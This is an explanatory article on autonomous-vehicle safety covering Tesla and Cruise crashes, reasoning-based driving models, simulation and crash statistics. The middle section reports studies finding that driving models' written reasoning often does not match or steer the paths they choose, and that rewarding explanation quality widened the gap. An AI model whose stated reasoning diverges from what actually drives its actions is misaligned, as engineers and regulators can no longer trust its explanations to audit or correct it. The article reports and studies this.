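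On a freeway the danger is to the people in the car, as two crashes in October 2025 showed. Both involved Teslas with driver assistance switched on. On 6 October, at about 9.25 p.m., a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry driver tried to avoid it, hit its rear and overturned. The Tesla then ran into a second lorry, and the car's 43-year-old driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol could not explain why the car had stopped. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 from behind on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver died.

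Nobody outside Tesla connected the crashes with driver assistance until August 2026. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, using the city, model, month and time of day. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) did the same for the Mesa crash. Tesla's reports on both crashes list the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car as stopped at 0 mph. The matches look sound, but Tesla blacked out the account of the crash and the software version in the Florida report as confidential, so the public can't tell whether the car was running FSD or the older Autopilot, or why it stopped.

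TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* gives the main possibilities. The cars may have braked for obstacles that weren't there, a known fault called phantom braking. Or the software may have stopped the cars because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill and weren't responding. OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026) describes a Tesla that did this with a drunk woman asleep at the wheel.

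If phantom braking was the cause, the software created the danger. If the drivers were unconscious, stopping was probably better than continuing unsupervised at 65 mph, and the fault was stopping in a live lane. A driver approaching at that speed who realises from 100 metres away that the car ahead isn't moving has about three and a half seconds to avoid it. Only Tesla's data can show which explanation is right.

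### Asking a person for help

A driverless car that has stopped because it is unsure can request remote assistance. It sends its camera views and a query to a staff member, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round a parked lorry. The car still drives itself and checks the suggestion against what it detects. Companies mostly avoid steering cars remotely because of the delay on a mobile connection.

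Remote assistance works well when requests are rare and arrive separately. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, about eight staff would be busy at any moment. If something makes every car ask every five minutes, the fleet would need about 100. Waymo had a surge in requests in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and the backlog left cars stalled at junctions. Fog and floods also affect many cars at once, so help may run short when the cars most need it.

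It is also too slow for anything that happens within seconds, such as the moments after a collision.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. On the night of 2 October, one of its driverless cars and a human-driven Nissan set off from a traffic light at Fifth and Market streets. A woman was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard but struck and ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

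The Cruise car's software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car stopped, but it was programmed to pull over and clear the lane after a minor collision of that kind, so it then drove forward about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

A considerate driver normally pulls over after a minor collision, and the Tesla deaths show why a car shouldn't stay in a live lane. But the choice of whether to pull over depended on knowing what the car had hit, and the software no longer had an accurate picture, even though one of the side cameras had the woman's legs in view. A human driver who had run over someone would know, without seeing her, that she might be under the car. Philip Koopman later argued that a "minimal risk condition" is an inadequate strategy in situations this complicated. At the least, a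 car that has hit a person and can't locate her should stay where it is.

Cruise's handling of the aftermath damaged the company as much as the crash did. Its early public account described the Nissan's part and left out the dragging. California's DMV said Cruise had not shown it the car's second movement at their meeting the next day, but Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play it all over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its cars, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

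In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and was fined $500,000. GM, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 and moved the technical work to driver assistance.

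## Do reasoning models and simulated driving fix the rare cases?

A car that stops when it meets something strange, such as a burst water main, may avoid a crash, but it can't get past the obstacle. Developers are trying two ways to improve how cars handle rare events. One is to build the driving model on a vision-language model, which has learned from a wide range of images and text, and train it to write out its reasoning before it chooses a path. The other is to generate simulated driving, so the car can practise events that no fleet has recorded.

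### From images to a sentence to a path

A self-driving fleet may never have recorded a horse-drawn cart, but the internet has many pictures and descriptions of them. A vision-language model has probably learned from these that horses are slow and easily frightened, and a driving model built on it might use that knowledge on the road. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model because it outputs a driving path as well as text.

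*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model receives two seconds of images from a wide-angle and a telephoto front camera, plus the car's own recent motion. An encoder turns each image into 160 tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. The vision-language model then writes about 40 tokens of explanation. If construction barriers close the left side of the lane, for example, it might write that the car is moving right to avoid them. A smaller network uses the model's internal state, which reflects both the images and the text, to generate the path. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps into 64 pairs of values. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and the path's curvature for a tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion turn these values into the car's positions for about the next six seconds.

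NVIDIA trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving, then on 700,000 clips with written explanations. An annotator who watches a whole clip can easily get the explanation wrong, for example by writing that the driver slowed for a pedestrian who stepped out only after the driver had braked. To avoid this, NVIDIA's annotators listed the possible causes from only the two seconds before a decision, then watched the next six seconds to label the decision. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the clips in a similar way.

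AutoVLA, a research model also from 2025, uses the same network for reasoning and for planning the path. It writes its reasoning and then continues the sequence with action tokens, each of which stands for a small movement of the car. It can skip the reasoning in easy scenes.

### Gains on hard scenes, and the delay

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained to output only a path:

| Measure | Path only | With reasoning |
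|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary scenes, best of six paths | 0.83 m | 0.79 m |
| Error on hard scenes, best of six paths | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |
| Simulated drives that left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated drives with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |
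| Time from images to path | 29 ms | 99 ms |

Reasoning cut the error by about 13% on hard scenes and 5% on ordinary ones, which fits the idea that it helps most with rare events. But the error is measured on the best of six paths, and a car can follow only one. In simulation, the clearest gain is that the car left the road in about 8 of 75 scenes instead of 13. The ranges for close encounters overlap, and the improvement disappears when counting only encounters that were the car's fault.

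In the simulator, AlpaSim, other road users repeat their recorded movements and never react to the car. NVIDIA also excluded any event that happened after the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images may be unreliable there. The results therefore omit events that followed the model's largest departures from the human's driving.

On a workstation graphics card, writing the explanation takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds, and a car at 65 mph travels 2 metres in those 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 34 billion in NVIDIA's largest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super. The smaller model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on a computer built for cars, during which a car at the same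 speed travels about 5 metres. It saves time by writing its reasoning only when needed, so it has to detect that a scene is unusual before it starts to reason. It may not reason at all about a strange scene that it mistakes for an ordinary one.

A much smaller model that generates no written reasoning has since outscored both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only model with 68 million parameters, against about 10 billion for Alpamayo-1.5. The research group trained it in under a day on 1,800 hours of public data. The model first learned to interpret the images and only later received the car's speed and points along the route, so that it couldn't use them as shortcuts.

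The comparison suggests that careful training can matter more than written reasoning on this kind of test. It wasn't quite even, though, because about 7 hours of the training data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which made the simulator's images familiar. It also doesn't show that reasoning is useless, since Alpamayo might have done worse without it.

### Does the car follow its written reasoning?

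Both the safety argument for these models and the hope of explaining their crashes depend on the text influencing the path. NVIDIA's experiments showed that this doesn't happen automatically. The company used reinforcement learning to reward a version of Alpamayo-R1 for good explanations, which another AI model graded from 0 to 5. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the share of paths that matched the text fell from 62% to 53%. The share rose to 85% only after NVIDIA also rewarded matching.

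A driving model's planned path can match its written reasoning without depending on it. For example, a navigation instruction to turn left may lead the model both to write about turning left and to plan a left turn. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for dependence by changing a model's reasoning text while keeping the images the same. They measured how far the path moved, then subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording.

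Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's text to give a different decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres caused by blanking the cameras. Deleting AutoVLA's text moved its path by 0.67 metres, but rewriting the decision moved it by only 0.26 metres, so the text's presence seemed to affect the path more than its meaning did.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the car went the way its unedited text indicated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5 did in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the same as tossing a coin. The test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because it is based on where the path ends. Many of their manoeuvres are small nudges around an obstacle, after which the car may have returned to the middle of its lane, and a nudge to the right on a road that bends left ends on the left. The edited-text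 experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that the text has only a weak influence.

The team then erased from the images the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped lorry. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, so they responded to the scene, but the path did not always follow the new explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what makes a car act as it does. For example, a car may drive through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a van is parked to one side. The car proceeds because of the light, the pedestrian would matter only if she stepped out, and the van is irrelevant. Four of the 13 models tested did worse than chance, and the best answered 70.6% of such questions correctly, although 83% of the questions had only two possible answers.

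Training for driving also lowered the models' scores by 2 to 34 percentage points compared with the general-purpose models they were built on. That is a problem for the approach, because general knowledge was the reason for starting from a vision-language model. Models that gave better answers did not tend to plan better paths, although 10 driving models is a small sample.

Written reasoning could be useful even if it doesn't steer the car, because learning to explain decisions may improve the network's internal picture of a scene. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that a faster model may keep the gains from this training but lose explanations that reflect how it decides. Such a model might drive better, but engineers couldn't rely on its text to learn why it crashed.

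*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a training method meant to remove the mismatch between a model's reasoning and the path it chooses. The method rewards the model for accurate paths and for reasoning that a separate critic network judges consistent with them. The researchers trained the model on American driving and tested it on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany. But they scored the paths against recorded drives, so the test can't show whether a car with more faithful reasoning would drive more safely.

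### Waymo's test of rare scenes

The main public test of rare events is Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, which Xu and colleagues built from rare scenes in Waymo's driving records. It has 4,021 clips, 1,505 of them reserved for testing. For each clip, a model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight, and must output a path for the next five seconds.

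Software found most of the scenes by searching Waymo's automatic labels for situations such as a cyclist losing control, a uniformed person directing traffic or a flooded road. Google's Gemini model also searched for rare objects, and people picked some scenes by hand. Because the labels come largely from Waymo's perception software, the search may miss scenes in which that software failed to detect the hazard.

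To score a scene, human raters find the moment when the hazard becomes visible and choose three possible paths, at least one of them good. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for being unsafe, illegal or late to react, and 1 for needless braking or wasted time. The model's path then earns points for being close to one of the rated paths, three seconds and five seconds ahead. At speeds above 40 km/h it gets full marks within 1 metre to either side at three seconds, and within 1.8 metres at five. The allowance along the road is four times as large. Outside the allowance, the score is

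s × 0.1^(r − 1)

where s is the raters' score and r is the miss divided by the allowance. A path that runs 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10 gets 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, at three seconds and the full 10 at five seconds, for an average of 6.6. The final score can't fall below 4.

Xu and colleagues describe six entries from 2025:

| Entry | Writes reasoning first? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
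| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |

The best entry, Poutine, writes out its reasoning, but the three reasoning models average only 0.08 points more than the others. Poutine's lead may come as much from its reinforcement learning as from its reasoning. It used the test's own score as the reward, while AutoVLA's reward was based on distance from the human path. The entries also trained on different data, so the table doesn't show how much reasoning itself helped.

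A model could average 8 out of 10 by driving perfectly in two thirds of the scenes and failing completely in the rest, since even a path into a wall gets 4. That may be why Poutine did so much worse when Sun and colleagues' reviewers looked for added danger. The test is also open-loop, so it can't measure compounding error.

### Practising events that never happened

A world model is a network that generates what a car's sensors would record next, given what they have just recorded and what the car does. The driving policy chooses an action based on the generated data, the world model generates the result, and the cycle repeats. AlpaSim instead rebuilds real streets from recordings, so its images become unreliable far from the recorded path.

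Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and learned from a huge collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and other road users, or set the weather by describing it in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, snow on a tropical street, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

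In simulation, a car can learn from its own mistakes through reinforcement learning. The driving model drives the same scene several times, the simulator scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The car can drift off course thousands of times and learn to recover without hurting anyone.

In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released AlpaGym, software for this, along with a world model for generating rare scenes. The company says that training in AlpaGym improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version without it. That is a large gain, much larger than the one from written reasoning in the first Alpamayo. But it is a gain in a simulated score, and crashes wouldn't necessarily fall by the same percentage.

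A policy trained this way also adapts to the simulator's faults. If simulated drivers always brake to let the car merge, the policy may learn to push in. It may learn to wait too long if those drivers repeat recorded movements and never make room.

### How close is simulated sensing to the real thing?

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to reproduce a real scene in simulation and run the same perception software on both versions. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in the real images and 90 in the simulated copies. If it misses a different 10 each time, the totals match but the results differ for 20 pedestrians. A fair test therefore compares individual objects as well as totals. Engineers can also compare the paths the driving policy produces in the two versions.

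In 2024, Carl Lindström and colleagues in Sweden made a large comparison of this kind using rebuilt street scenes. They found that training perception models on some simulated images made them more robust to the simulator's flaws and, in some cases, improved their results on real images. Two standard measures of image similarity also closely tracked the gap between the models' results on real and simulated images, so engineers may be able to estimate it without running every detector.

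Success in a simulator is a poor guide to gains on real roads. In Panwar and colleagues' study, training on simulated fog helped a lot in simulated fog, but in Mohamed and Huang's study, it barely helped in real fog.

These methods need a real recording to compare with the simulation, so they cannot check a simulated tornado or any other event that fleets have never recorded. World models are most attractive for those events. Waymo's announcement gives no measure of the gap between simulation and reality, even for ordinary streets.

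Floodwater is hard to simulate. Still water reflects most of a lidar pulse away from the car, so a real scan may have a hole where the water is. A model that learned mainly from videos could easily generate a flat surface there, and a car trained on it would learn the wrong pattern. The announcement mentions only camera and lidar data, not radar, which Waymo's cars also use. It also doesn't explain how the simulation handles the forces on a car in water, which determine whether the tyres keep their grip.

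### Simulated floods and real ones

Waymo wrote in February that simulating "the impossible" prepares its software for rare situations long before its cars encounter them on public roads. In April, one of those cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio, which led to the May recall.

On 18 November a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. On Oak Street, water spouted from manhole covers and covered two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) says several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

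These incidents don't show that the simulated floods failed, because Waymo has not said whether it trained its cars on them, or whether the car in San Antonio ran software that had benefited from them. The car in April drove into water it should have avoided, while the one on Oak Street stopped when there was a way past. Stopping is much safer, and may reflect more cautious software since the recall, but two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

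The floods also differed from the simulated example. In a completely flooded cul-de-sac, the right decision is to turn around. On Oak Street, the car had the harder task of working out which lanes were still usable and moving over in heavy traffic. Practising the most dramatic version of a rare event may not prepare a car for a half-flooded street in traffic.

DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column, makes a similar argument, attributing Waymo's recalls for floods and road works to more than a defect in world models. In its view, no model can list every situation in advance, and a model can fail even in a familiar situation when that situation comes with a new speed, traffic flow or temporary sign. It argues that developers should put more effort into quickly turning each real failure into new training data and tests. By 2025, Waymo was already searching its real driving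 records for flooded roads, so it was not relying on simulation alone.

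## How safe are driverless cars, and how safe is safe enough?

Driverless cars have driven into floodwater and closed lanes, but human drivers do that too. Researchers compare the safety of the two by how often each crashes over the same distance. Injuries are common enough to compare this way, but deaths are so rare that comparing them takes an enormous amount of driving.

### How many miles would prove it?

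Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as people. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a tiny F is almost exactly e^(−nF). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To be 95% confident of beating that rate, a fleet needs a clean record over a distance where cars no safer than people would have only a 5% chance of one:

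e^(−nF) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At its present pace, Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about 46 weeks. Waymo had counted 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, so it passed 275 million in early July and had probably driven close to 390 million by early December.

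Its record is not clean, though. By January 2026 Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either, according to Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Each death raises the distance needed for the same confidence:

| Deaths observed | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
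| 3 | 711 million |

With no more than two deaths, Waymo would reach the required distance in the summer of 2027.

Small differences take much longer to detect. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take Waymo about 36 years. Koopman expects clear comparisons of fatality rates at around 2 billion miles.

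Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, points out in Zipper's article that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million. But two crashes are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth of the average to about four times the average. The units also differ, because the national figure counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and a crash that kills one person can involve two or more cars.

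Engineers can also use evidence other than mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose tests leave them 90% sure that a car causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that it causes 2. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be about 98% sure of the lower figure. This approach requires much less driving than relying on mileage alone, but the result depends heavily on the initial 90%, which usually comes from the company's own tests.

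Software updates complicate both methods. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that vehicle safety research commonly pools different versions of a technology, and that most of its miles are recent anyway. The school-bus fault supports Koopman's view, because a new release introduced it and the millions of miles driven earlier could not have revealed it.

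### What the crash records show

Waymo's figures for city streets up to June 2026, in crashes per million miles, are:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The 95% figure is based on three serious crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one, so a few missing reports could noticeably change the result.

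The injury figure is much more certain. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The gap is smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 compared with 169 expected. These make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed studies that its own employees co-wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The reduction has stayed near 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The paper's own analysis compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data from the companies. Its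 results are consistent with Kusano's studies, but this method can't measure how often the cars crash.

Insurance claims provide a way to check safety without relying on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims, which people make against the party they hold responsible. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a follow-up covering 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury.

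The best independent analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of its cars 40% less often, which is some evidence that needless braking is not causing a large number of rear-end crashes.

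Even this study used mileage supplied by Waymo. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Zoox or Tesla's robotaxis, and the evidence that driverless cars are safer applies, for now, only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

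### Is the human baseline fair?

Many people never report their crashes, but driverless car companies must report theirs. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

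The choice of roads matters more. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, objects in Zipper's article that Waymo has driven mostly on slow urban streets. Waymo's baseline leaves out freeways, uses crashes from the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but this weighting has a large effect. Waymo's injury rate is similar everywhere, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human baseline is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's advantage looks largest in San Francisco, at 90%, mainly because the baseline there is so high.

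IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco. It counted all police-reportable crashes, not just those with injuries, and covered earlier years, so both figures can be right. If its human mileage included freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, that would also make the reduction look smaller.

Koopman points out that empty cars have no passengers to injure. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, which could explain part of the difference in injuries. It doesn't explain the similar difference in airbag deployments, because the airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

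Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so Swiss Re compared them with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, many of which brake automatically in an emergency. Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to Waymo (2024). The two comparisons imply that newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so vehicle age accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

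### What an average can hide

Waymo suspended service in the Bay Area during the November storms, but many people kept driving. The human baseline includes their storm crashes, but Waymo has no miles from those storms to compare. This hardly distorts the average human crash rate. If people do 2% of their driving in storms and crash three times as often in them, their overall crash rate is only 4% higher than their fair-weather rate.

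The bigger problem is that the average is almost no guide to how the car would drive in a storm. Suppose people crash three times as often in storms as in fair weather, and a driverless car crashes 80% less often than people in fair weather but five times as often as people in storms. If it did 2% of its driving in storms, it would still have about 52% fewer crashes than people overall. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the car was safe to send out in a storm. A car that stays parked in storms produces no data on driving in them. Waymo says snow is also absent from both its own data and its baseline.

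School buses may be a real example. Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than people at stopping for them, though Waymo says its record around school buses is better than that of human drivers. Freeways are another example. Potter notes that Waymo has cited its 95% and 82% figures in earlier disputes, but these cover only surface streets, so they weren't relevant to California's objection to its freeway driving.

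### Four meanings of "safe enough"

The simplest standard is that driverless cars should be safer than the average driver. That average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog (2026) argues that this makes the standard far too low. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock cite. If removing drunk drivers eliminated all of those deaths, the human fatality rate would fall from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show they were safer would grow from 275 million miles to about 466 million.

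British law has adopted a stricter standard, that of a careful and competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel, so there is no crash rate for them. Companies compare their cars with a simulated driver instead.

Waymo's own standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, which it sets out in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It lists the hazards, sets a limit for each, and collects test results to show that the car stays within that limit. For road works, the claim might be that the car enters a closed lane less than once in a given number of miles, and the evidence might come from simulation, test tracks and supervised drives. Outsiders can inspect such an argument in a way they can't inspect a neural network. But the company chooses the limits, and it doesn't test for hazards it hasn't listed. Waymo uses this process to approve its software before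 release, but its cars still drove into closed lanes after a fix.

The last standard is compliance with formal rules. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance systems, proposed a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The following car, at speed v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond, may be accelerating at a during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The safe distance is

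d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop.

For an example, take a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one, while the following car manages at least 6 and 3.75. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the safe distances are:

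| Road | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 14 m | 35 m |
| Wet | 17 m | 47 m |
| Front car on a dry patch, following car on a wet one | 25 m | 76 m |

The rule is precise enough for anyone to check, but its safety depends on the numbers engineers put into it. On a wet road, a car set for a dry one will follow 12 metres too closely at 100 km/h and still satisfy the formula. The rule also fails if the car's perception system never detects the car in front. Another RSS rule requires caution where something blocks the view, but how cautiously the car drives depends on how fast engineers assume a hidden pedestrian might appear.

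### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica and was driving, empty, up the next street at 17 mph. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a 9-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

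Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the comparison is right, the car's quick reaction spared her a much worse injury.

The 14 mph figure comes from a model called NIEON, which represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applies the model to reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes between avoiding a dangerous situation and responding to one. NIEON tests only the response. The simulated driver starts with the car's own speed and position when the danger appears, so in the Santa Monica case that driver was also going 17 mph past a school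 at drop-off time.

A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The car went from 17 mph to 6, so the distance it had was enough to stop a car from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

If the car had been driving 2 mph slower, at the 15 mph limit of the stretch of road it had just left, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached the girl. This estimate relies on Waymo's figures for the car's speed and assumes that the girl would have appeared the same distance ahead.

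Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, makes this objection without the arithmetic, arguing that a child running out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off and that a careful driver would already have slowed down. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars nearby. By September, the NTSB had not determined the cause of the crash.

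Waymo's comparison is therefore decent evidence that the car reacted faster than a person would have. It can't show that the car drove as well as a careful person, because the simulated person couldn't choose a speed. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a successor to NIEON developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, and described it as a "careful, competent" benchmark. But Waymo presents ReD, like NIEON, as a benchmark for collision avoidance, so it may have the same limitation.

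Crash rates don't have this problem. A car that drives too fast past schools will hit more children, however quickly it reacts, and Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes includes those collisions. Koopman's objection to the model is strong, but it is much weaker against the overall record, although Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for streets near schools.

### Should imperfect cars be on the road now?

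More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon whose analysis of Waymo's data is reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), makes a similar case on public health grounds. Waymo estimated that at 4 million miles a week it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, which would be about one every five or six days at 6 million miles a week.

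The argument depends on early cars continuing to improve. Suppose driverless cars take over a fifth of American driving, on which about 8,000 people die each year. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 800 lives a year, or 8,000 over ten years. If the country instead waited those ten years for cars that are 80% safer, it would then save 6,400 lives a year. If the early cars never improved, waiting would have saved more lives in total within another year and a half. If they also became 80% safer by the end of the ten years, deploying early would stay 8,000 lives ahead. Experience on the road probably speeds up improvement, but Waymo's repeated trouble with closed lanes shows that it doesn't fix every problem quickly.

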